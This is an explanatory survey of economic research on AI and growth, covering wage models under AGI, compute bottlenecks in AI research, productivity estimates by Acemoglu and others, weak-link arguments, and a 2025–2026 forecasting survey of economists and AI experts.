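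On the second path, compute is plentiful and automation is limited by the available algorithms. Suppose the economy has 36,000 units of compute but nobody knows how to automate nursing. Machines do all the accounting, output is 600, and nurses earn 3 because their work is scarce. Once someone finds a way to automate nursing, output jumps to 1,000 and the wage drops to 1. Restrepo shows that on this path, automating the last task open to a group of workers always cuts their wage. Workers whose tasks are automated later can earn large premiums until then, so he considers ways for workers to share these risks a central policy question.

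This qualifies the most optimistic result in the chapter, that total wages with AGI are at least as high as in an economy with no AI at all. Restrepo proves it by imagining that a small group of workers moves to a zone without AGI, where they could produce what they did before. An efficient economy would not gain output from the move, so their wages outside the zone must add up to at least as much. In the example, the nurses' wage of 1 is higher than the 0.5 they would earn without AI, but lower than the 3 they were earning before AGI. The result is therefore compatible with Korinek and Suh's model, where wages collapse from a peak that earlier automation created. The proof also assumes that compute and labor are the only scarce inputs, since workers in the zone would otherwise have to compete with AI for land and energy.

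### When compute also does the science

In an extension of the model, compute does scientific work too. If ideas get harder to find at a rate $\beta$ and compute grows at a rate $g_Q$, long-run growth is

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

If $1/\beta$ is 0.32, in line with the estimate for the US economy, and compute grows by 20 percent a year, technology would grow by 6.4 percent a year and output by 26.4 percent. Wages would also grow by 6.4 percent, because their ceiling is fixed only in units of compute, and better technology raises the value of compute and therefore of the labor that saves it. Labor's share of output would still fall toward zero, since output would grow faster than wages.

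Growth does not explode in this version, because compute is assumed to grow at a constant rate. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of output on compute at a constant price, compute would grow faster as output rose, and growth would accelerate.

### The published comment

In *Discussion*, a response in the NBER volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise the model but question four parts of it. Their first objection is that the definition of AGI is too demanding, since computers could hardly replace athletes when human struggle is part of what spectators pay for. This objection has little effect on the growth results, because output can still grow without limit if machines can do enough tasks to sustain growth, even if they cannot do all of them.

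Second, they criticize the assumption that doubling labor and compute doubles output. A shortage of rare minerals could limit growth however much compute there was. The assumption also covers what people want, because Restrepo's formula goes directly from tasks to the value consumers get from them. As people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare and entertainment, and they may want work that fulfils them. Supplementary tasks could then become more valuable than they can in the model.

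Thompson and colleagues point out that comparing wages with those in a world without automation does not show whether today's workers would gain, since the economy is already partly automated. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson finding that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to stop workers from being paid what they contribute.

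The last criticism is that Restrepo assumes compute will grow without explaining who would pay for it. Gains in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48 percent a year in 1994–2004 to 8 percent a year in 2008–2013. Better algorithms can help, and from 2014 to 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. But if progress in both hardware and algorithms slowed, more compute would require proportionally more spending, and investment might stop while people were still cheaper than machines for many tasks. One study that Thompson and colleagues cite found that, for jobs computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

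The processor figures are old, and the 3.3-fold yearly growth in AI chips shows no shortage of investment so far, but spending on chips cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If compute stopped growing, the first step of Restrepo's argument would fail, and people might keep doing some bottleneck work.

### Can a shortage of compute hold back AI research?

In Restrepo's model, the compute needed for each task eventually settles at a constant level. AI research could instead keep lowering it, which would increase the supply of AI labor without any new chips. But researchers also need compute to run experiments. If thinking cannot replace experiments, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress no matter how many AI researchers those chips could run.

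*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much more compute the companies used per employee as it became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A large increase would mean that the two were easy to substitute.

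Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labor can replace compute in AI research depends on how they measure compute. When they use raw compute, the elasticity of substitution with labor is 2.58, so plentiful labor can largely make up for scarce compute. But experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu instead count how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could run, the estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. More efficient algorithms would not relieve this shortage, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for leading models in the same proportion.

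A robustness check that calculates the price of compute differently gives a third estimate, lowering the first elasticity from above one to 0.893. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but compute eventually becomes a bottleneck when the elasticity is below one. The table shows what each value would mean if research labor grew while compute for experiments stayed fixed, assuming both inputs matter equally at the start.

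| Elasticity | Research effort with 1,000 times the labor | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.583 | × 330 | None |
| 0.893 | × 16 | × 325 |
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 |

An elasticity of substitution just below one still allows an enormous increase in research before a shortage of compute stops it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a post in which Epoch AI similarly argues that how long a software-driven acceleration could last depends on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other.

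The data are too weak to show which of these values is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year. This implies that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, which they acknowledge could badly distort the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labor and compute each team gets, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

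Chan and colleagues also find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may show little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones and may get better at it. *TasteVal* (2026) provides some direct evidence that reasoning can substitute for some experimental compute. In this test, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 chose and interpreted experiments at four levels of reasoning effort, and it got more out of the same experimental compute when it reasoned more. The test does not show how much compute could be saved this way.

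Another approach measures how much research speeds up as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points, and that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, those 6.5 points would have to multiply research effort by 2.7, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point. Anthropic engineers' estimate that AI has made them four times as productive implies a gain of only about 9 percent per point since early 2025, and that estimate is probably too high.

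That gain appears to be rising as models improve, so the average may understate the effect of the newest ones. But a shortage of compute for experiments would reduce the gain again as AI labor became more plentiful, and the threshold could then remain unmet even as models kept improving.

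## Why other economists expect modest or slow gains

Growth might barely speed up even if computing power stayed plentiful. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, calculates that firms will find only a small part of today's work worth automating with AI over ten years. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford argue that the tasks left to people will limit output however cheap the automated ones become. Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University makes a similar argument about research.

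### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how small improvements in one part of an economy affect the whole. For example, if a task accounts for 5 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.5 percent more productive. Acemoglu therefore needs only the share of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each to estimate what AI adds to total factor productivity (TFP), and he calculates these from four inputs.

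| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US tasks that AI could affect | 20% | Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings of GPT-4 and software built on it |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A 2024 study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues |
| Labor cost saved on each automated task | 27% | Average of two experiments with AI assistants, in customer support (14%) and professional writing (40%) |
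| Labor's share of the cost of these tasks | 57% | US industry data |

The estimate is the product of the four:

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.0071$$

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year. Of every $100 of costs, AI affects $4.60, of which about $2.60 is labor. AI saves 27 percent of that labor cost, or 71 cents. Acemoglu lowers the estimate to less than 0.53 percent because the experiments behind the 27 percent figure covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expects smaller savings on tasks where a good decision depends on context.

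Two of the inputs are out of date. The 20 percent figure reflects what GPT-4 could do in 2023, and newer models can write whole programs and plan AI experiments. The 27 percent figure applies to people working faster with an assistant. If an AI agent does the whole task, the firm saves nearly all the labor cost, minus what it pays for computing power and for someone to check the result.

The 23 percent is harder to judge. It comes from computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one purpose, whereas many firms can share the cost of a general language model. But the figure also represents everything that slows adoption, and better models don't necessarily make firms reorganise faster.

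Doubling the first three inputs would raise the estimate eightfold, to 5.7 percent over ten years, or about 0.55 percent a year. That would be large by recent standards but far from transformative. Anyone who expects much more has to believe that AI will take over most work within the decade or raise productivity in ways the formula leaves out.

Those who expect larger gains say Acemoglu's estimate leaves out a great deal, including any AI better than the systems of 2023. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists four ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity. His estimate covers two, automating new tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. It omits improvements to tasks that machines already do, as well as entirely new tasks, some of which he thinks could be harmful. It also omits faster scientific progress. Economists at the International Monetary Fund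 who applied his method to Europe looked only five years ahead because it doesn't capture long-term transformation.

In June 2026, Acemoglu still put the gain at roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He nevertheless signed the economists' public statement on AI a month later. After two years of rapid progress in AI, such an estimate is plausible only if adoption is very slow or most firms have little use for the new abilities.

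### Estimates in between

Other economists have used similar methods and reached higher estimates. They include Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, and the bank Goldman Sachs. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares their assumptions and results. The table gives the estimated gains in percentage points of growth per year.

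| Estimate | Place and period | Measure | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US, ten years | TFP | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | US, to 2035 | Productivity and GDP | 0.15 |
| OECD, 2024 | US, ten years | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, from tasks | Ten years | TFP | 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, from past technologies | Ten years | Productivity | 0.8–1.3 |
| OECD, 2025 | US, UK and similar economies, ten years | Output per worker | 0.4–1.3 |
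| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US, ten years after wide adoption | Output per worker | 1.5 |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points is for TFP, while Goldman Sachs measures output per worker. To allow for extra investment, Aghion and Bunel multiply a TFP gain by about 1.5 to get the gain in output per worker, so their estimate is equivalent to about 1 point on Goldman Sachs's measure.

The estimates differ mostly because economists disagree about how much work AI will take over and how soon. Penn Wharton assumes that AI could affect 40 percent of GDP, twice Acemoglu's share, but keeps his assumption that 23 percent of the affected work can be automated profitably. In its model, AI's boost to annual productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and productivity in 2075 is only 3.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. Aghion and Bunel keep Acemoglu's formula but choose higher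 inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. As a check, they estimate that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 if it matched the American computer boom around 2000.

The OECD includes two effects that Acemoglu leaves out. An industry that uses AI can sell its products more cheaply to other industries, which spreads the gain. But Baumol's cost disease reduces the overall gain, because industries with slow productivity growth come to make up more of the economy.

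Even an extra 1.5 percentage points a year would only about double productivity growth in rich countries, which has been 1 to 1.5 percent in recent decades. Total factor productivity growth would still fall well short of three to five times its historical average, the threshold Brynjolfsson and colleagues require for AI to count as transformative. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Aghion and Bunel, who expect the boost to be temporary unless AI automates the production of ideas.

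### What happens when half of all tasks are free

Acemoglu's method works for small changes, but the effect of large ones depends on how well the tasks AI makes cheaper can substitute for the rest. Aghion, Jones and Jones concluded in their chapter on AI that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists often call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a loss that improving the other parts would not have prevented.

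Suppose 100 people do two equally important kinds of task, 50 on each. Machines then make one kind free and unlimited. The table shows how much output rises, depending on what the 50 displaced workers do next. The last column uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation.

| Elasticity | If the displaced workers do nothing else | If they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 2 |
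| 0.3 | × 1.3 | × 2.7 |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 4 |

If the tasks cannot replace one another at all, output doubles only because twice as many people now do the remaining work. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the abundance of free machine work doubles output again, to four times its original level.

A fourfold gain is enormous, but it happens once. Spread over 20 years, it adds about 7 percentage points to annual growth, while a doubling adds 3.5. Spread over 50 years, they add 2.8 and 1.4 points. Once the change is complete, growth from this source stops unless machines take over more tasks.

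Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to shares of GDP. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. If everything software does now became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by about 2 percent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3, the value they prefer. This estimate covers only what software does now, and an AI that writes software cheaply can also take over other work.

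They therefore try a more ambitious case, in which machines do all cognitive work for free. They assume that this work accounts for half of labor income, or one third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, their formula gives a gain of 19 percent, though their March 2026 draft reports 18. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes the 19 percent as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs. That appears to be a slip, since replacing half of all inputs would give a gain of 35 percent.

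The 19 percent gain is sensitive to two assumptions. The first is that displaced cognitive workers produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were equally useful there, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent. The second assumption, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, matters more. At 0.5 the original calculation gives a gain of 50 percent, and at 0.75 it gives 238 percent. Alwyn Young, whose work Jones and Tonetti cite, estimates an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labor, but nobody has directly measured how well individual tasks can replace one another.

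### How fast the weak links disappear

The economic record offers some support for expecting slow change. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. In the essay that Conversable Economist discusses, Charles Jones points out that the computers on people's desks are about 100 million times as powerful as those of the early 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

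Even so, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. In their model, a firm automates a task when machines and people cost the same, so the gain comes only afterward, as machines improve faster than people do. Suppose a task costs $100 either way at first, and wages and machine prices don't change. At the rates of improvement that Jones and Tonetti use for business as a whole, the task would cost about $45 with machines after 20 years, compared with about $90 with people.

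To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken them over in different years. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. On these ratings, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation was actually half as fast, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

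Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future in a model where new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and higher output pays for more research. In one version, machines keep improving at the rate they have in business as a whole. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | As in business as a whole | As in the computer industry |
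|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long run | 19% a year, approached very slowly | Infinite income before 2060 |

The long-run results assume that the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero. If a few percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. They suggest that caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten may resist automation for decades. In the slower version, it would take about 75 years before anyone could tell from growth rates which of these futures was coming. Income per person in 2060 would be only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed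 at 2 percent.

The slower version is also close to an explosion. Its long-run growth rate is

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{1-0.95} = 19\%$$

where $n$ is population growth and $\Phi$ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. At a $\Phi$ of 0.90 the same formula gives 9 percent, at 0.98 it gives 49 percent, and above 1 growth explodes. Past data can't pin $\Phi$ down that precisely. The evidence for a slow start is therefore better than the evidence about where growth ends up.

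Economists who expect an acceleration reply that machines can take over the weak links too, and that automating the last ones raises output most. If no task can substitute for another, automating half of them doubles output, automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred. Both sides accept this arithmetic but disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks.

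Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a later version of the simulations, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come much earlier than Jones assumes. He also objects to the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti allow new ways of doing old tasks, as when farmers replaced the ox and plow with a tractor, but not new tasks. A new essential task could be another weak link that holds back output. But a firm could also redesign a product so that it no longer needs a slow step, which would remove a bottleneck without automating it.

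The forecasts have also changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an earlier version in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. The fast scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual US rate, so its dates would have to be later even if the rest were right.

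Weak links may make AI more dangerous even as they delay its benefits. Charles Jones observes that damage to one link can break a chain. Someone could use a superhuman AI programmer to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before it made the economy much richer.

### Research that has to wait for experiments

In many models of explosive growth, much of the acceleration comes from research. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if AI became extremely intelligent. He finds that the answer depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

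About one third of research spending goes to machines, materials and buildings, and two thirds to people. If the machines, materials and buildings became infinitely productive, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks was 0.5, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But AI cannot replace a microscope or a particle accelerator. If it could improve only half of the non-labor tasks, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

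The limit rises quickly once machines also take over work researchers do now. The table assumes machines are infinitely good at every task they perform, including non-labor tasks.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | × 2.25 |
| 25% | × 4 |
| 50% | × 9 |
| 90% | × 225 |

Jones counts AI as transformative for a field if it makes progress ten times as fast. In this model, that requires machines to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks. If machines do 60 percent of the tasks, they must become about 100 times as productive to produce a tenfold speed-up, but at 80 percent a tenfold improvement is enough. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" would not reach this threshold if most of the work had to happen outside the data center.

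Some evidence supports the value of 0.5. In a 2019 study of research teams in hundreds of fields, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones found strong bottlenecks everywhere, with an elasticity of about 0.5 in the typical field. But they compared teams with different people, so the study provides little direct evidence about what happens when machines improve. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but his own field, economics, has not advanced at anything like that rate.

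Drug development shows how experiments and approval can limit the pace of progress. Suppose designing a drug takes three years, and trials and approval take another seven. An AI that designed the drug instantly would cut the total from ten years to seven. A tenfold speed-up would require trials and approval to take only one year, and patients would still not benefit until doctors prescribed the drug. Mathematics and software design involve far less waiting, so Jones thinks AI could speed them up enormously. Faster progress in those fields would not remove bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy.

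These limits apply to the initial speed-up. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, as in semi-endogenous growth theory, some of the gain is later lost.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes another way AI could hold back research. In its model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, which at first encourages firms to attempt radical innovations. But AI also helps their competitors, so each invention earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Beyond some level of automation, firms may prefer safer, smaller advances. Growth can still rise in the model, because innovations come more often. A study cited in the paper offers some evidence that research is narrowing in practice. It found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has shrunk by almost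 5 percent.

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is Davidson and colleagues' network model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks. Jones studies one field at a time and holds its budget and prices fixed. In the network model, by contrast, progress in software could help engineers design laboratory robots, which could then do experiments that people do now. A field that automated its experiments this way would move down the table, from a limit of 4 towards one of 225. Agrawal and colleagues also think that AI systems that constantly revise scientific models as data arrive could speed up discovery in ways that Jones's analysis doesn't fully capture.

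How far such progress can go depends on whether researchers can replace slow experiments with faster methods. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years, even with unlimited robots. It could be shorter if researchers found an early sign in the blood that predicted the result, or built a simulation that regulators trusted. AI might help with either, but proving that either works would itself take slow trials.

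## What economists forecast, and what they disagree about

Economists who expect modest gains from AI may doubt that it will become very capable, or that very capable AI would change the economy much. Acemoglu's estimate depends partly on what AI could do in 2023, whereas Jones and Tonetti find a limited gain even if machines did all cognitive work for free. To separate these doubts, Karger and colleagues asked survey respondents how capable AI would be by 2030, and then how the US economy would perform at each level of capability. Most of the economists who answered expected large advances in AI but only slightly faster growth.

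### Who took part and what they considered

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They found economists through publications on AI or growth, conference programmes and the top 100 economics departments, and also invited well-known economists such as Nobel prize winners. The industry group came from companies that build or apply leading AI models, and the policy group from US think tanks and research institutions. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

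Respondents considered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, which can also do years of research in months or days and manage a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots in this scenario can clean any kitchen and fix the plumbing faster and more reliably than most people.

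The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not firms use it. An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more.

### Large advances, ordinary growth

On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47.4 percent chance and the rapid scenario a 14.0 percent chance, or 61.4 percent together. The table compares the groups and combines the two AI groups as "AI experts". The growth figures are medians.

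| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Expected yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists expected annual economic growth of 2.5 percent for 2025–2029, close to the recent rate of 2.4 percent. This was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison. Rapid AI progress would raise their forecast to 3.3 percent. Even among AI experts, the most optimistic group, the median forecast was far below the 30 percent that defines explosive growth.

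Economists expected larger changes in who works and who owns the wealth.

| Economists' median forecasts | Recent value | 2050 | 2050, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income, 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
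| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Part of the fall that economists forecast in the rapid scenario comes from an ageing population, so Karger and colleagues compared that scenario with the slow one, in which economists expected 59.2 percent. Participation was 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario, or about 11 million people in today's population.

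TFP growth of 2.5 percent would be two and a half times the recent rate, just short of the three to five times the historical average that Brynjolfsson and colleagues set as the threshold for transformative AI. So the median economist thinks AI could surpass people at most kinds of work without quite transforming the economy by this measure.

The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. Under rapid progress, the typical economist's 80 percent range for growth in 2045–2049 was 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for that scenario, and the pooled forecast gave about a one-in-seven chance of labor force participation below 45 percent, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the labor force.

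According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the written explanations, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to clearly raise productivity. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, trade wars and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that outweighed these factors.

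Forecasts of AI use suggest that economists expect slow adoption. They expected generative AI to assist with 10 percent of work hours in 2030, or 24 percent if AI progress was rapid. Even in the rapid case, people would do about three quarters of their work without generative AI, so it could hardly transform the economy.

Economists and the public differed more over policy than over growth. Only 13.7 percent of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. Economists most favoured retraining displaced workers, which 71.8 percent supported, although several doubted that it could keep up with rapid automation.

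### Does the disagreement concern AI or economics?

Cunningham argued in 2025, after comparing published forecasts, that economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. In the forecasts he collected, AI adds between 0.07 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. Acemoglu, whose forecast is the lowest, assumes AI will affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Korinek and Suh, whose forecast is near the top, assume machines will be able to do every task within 20 years. All three economists assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, and much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from what they assume about AI.

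Other gaps are harder to explain this way. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's estimate with Aghion and Bunel's. The two differ partly because they use different figures for how much work firms will find it profitable to automate, which depends on costs and management as well as on AI. Cunningham's range also mixes forecasts with scenarios. The 30 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* model, whose lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

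Karger and colleagues tested the claim on their respondents. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions, and divided the variance, which measures how spread out the forecasts are, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
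| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts reflects individual economists' own stated uncertainty rather than disagreement between them. For growth, about 98 percent of the disagreement is about the outcome within a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive.

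The result depends on respondents expecting rapid progress to raise growth only a little. For example, two economists might both expect growth of 2.4 percent without rapid progress and 3.4 percent with it. If one gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and the other 20 percent, roughly the range of the middle half of the sample, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30 percent, the same disagreement about AI would make their forecasts differ by 3.6 points. Cunningham's comparison includes models in which capable AI has such large effects, while the survey contains few people who expect them, so each conclusion may be right about the group it describes.

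The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics:

- The scenarios say nothing about progress after 2030. Two economists who agree on 2030 may imagine very different AI in 2045, and the method treats the resulting gap in their 2050 forecasts as economic.
- Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, so it ignores disagreement over which of the two is more likely. A rough calculation from the median forecasts suggests that this explains only about a tenth of the disagreement over growth in 2025–2029.
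- They capped growth at 10 percent a year when pooling the forecasts, although some experts predicted much more. They also dropped the 11 to 21 percent of economists' distributions, depending on the question, that were not consistent across scenarios.

The first of these matters most because it makes the 2025–2029 result more convincing than the 2050 result, and the growth models that predict an acceleration are mostly about the later period.

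### Is the rapid scenario full automation?

In the rapid scenario, machines are capable of nearly full automation. Robots can perform all factory tasks, including those that need the most dexterity, and people mostly set the overall direction. But the scenario doesn't specify how many robots and chips exist or how much they cost. A firm saves nothing by replacing a worker with a machine that costs as much, until the machine gets cheaper or better.

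The earlier growth forecast covers the five years to the beginning of 2030, while the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030. An economist could therefore predict 3.3 percent for that period and still expect an explosion in growth soon afterwards. If growth averaged 2.4 percent in the first three years, it would have to average 4.7 percent in the last two to produce a five-year average of 3.3 percent.

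The forecast for 2045–2049 doesn't have this problem, because firms would have had about 15 years to adopt the technology and build robots. Yet economists expected growth of 3.5 percent, unemployment of 6 percent and more than half of adults in the labor force. Their forecasts imply that GDP in 2050 would be only 25 percent larger than they otherwise expect. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation gives that gain when machines take over about 11 percent of the tasks people would otherwise do.

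So the typical respondent did not picture an economy in which machines did almost everything. Some may have considered that possibility but concluded that bottlenecks or regulation would prevent it. Others may have read an unfamiliar scenario and simply added a percentage point to a familiar growth rate. The survey results don't show how many did each, so they are weak evidence on whether economists reject the growth models described by Trammell and Korinek. Trammell also co-wrote the survey.

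### How selection and framing could affect the answers

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3 percent) completed the survey. Those willing to spend a day on questions about AI may be more interested in it than their colleagues, which would make economists look more impressed by AI than they are. Only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the list of well-known economists. The respondents were also younger, more often European and less widely published than all the economists invited, taken as a group.

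Karger and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for experience and continent. This lowered one of the headline results, economists' median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress, from 58 percent to 55 percent. The difference is small compared with the economists' uncertainty but larger than the gap between some of the groups.

The questionnaire may have pulled growth forecasts towards past rates. Each growth question came with a chart of historical growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. Respondents also saw an earlier panel's predictions about AI progress, including 47.9 percent for the moderate scenario. The economists' average was 47.4 percent. They may have reached that figure independently, but the survey provides no way to check.

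The question about AI progress was also indirect. Respondents estimated which scenario a panel of experts would choose in 2030, so their answers could differ from their own views of the technology if they expected the experts to disagree or to be hard to impress. The $500 prizes rewarded well-argued explanations because nobody could yet judge the forecasts' accuracy.

None of this seems likely to turn a true median forecast of 20 or 30 percent growth into 3.5 percent. But the median could easily hide a minority who expect very fast growth, because extreme forecasts have little effect on a median.

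### The Wall Street Journal's survey

Karger and colleagues mostly failed to recruit well-known economists, but some gave their views to the Wall Street Journal in June 2026. The 16 participants included Acemoglu and the labor economist David Autor, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). They were almost evenly split as a group on whether AI was already reducing employment, according to *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, from Windfall Trust's newsletter on the economics of AI.

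Jason Furman, a former White House economist, described the total effect on jobs as "small to zero" and thought the evidence of reduced hiring was weak. Autor expected effects within five to ten years and warned that institutions were not ready. Both could be right, since they were talking about different periods. Michael Strain pointed out that real wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution.

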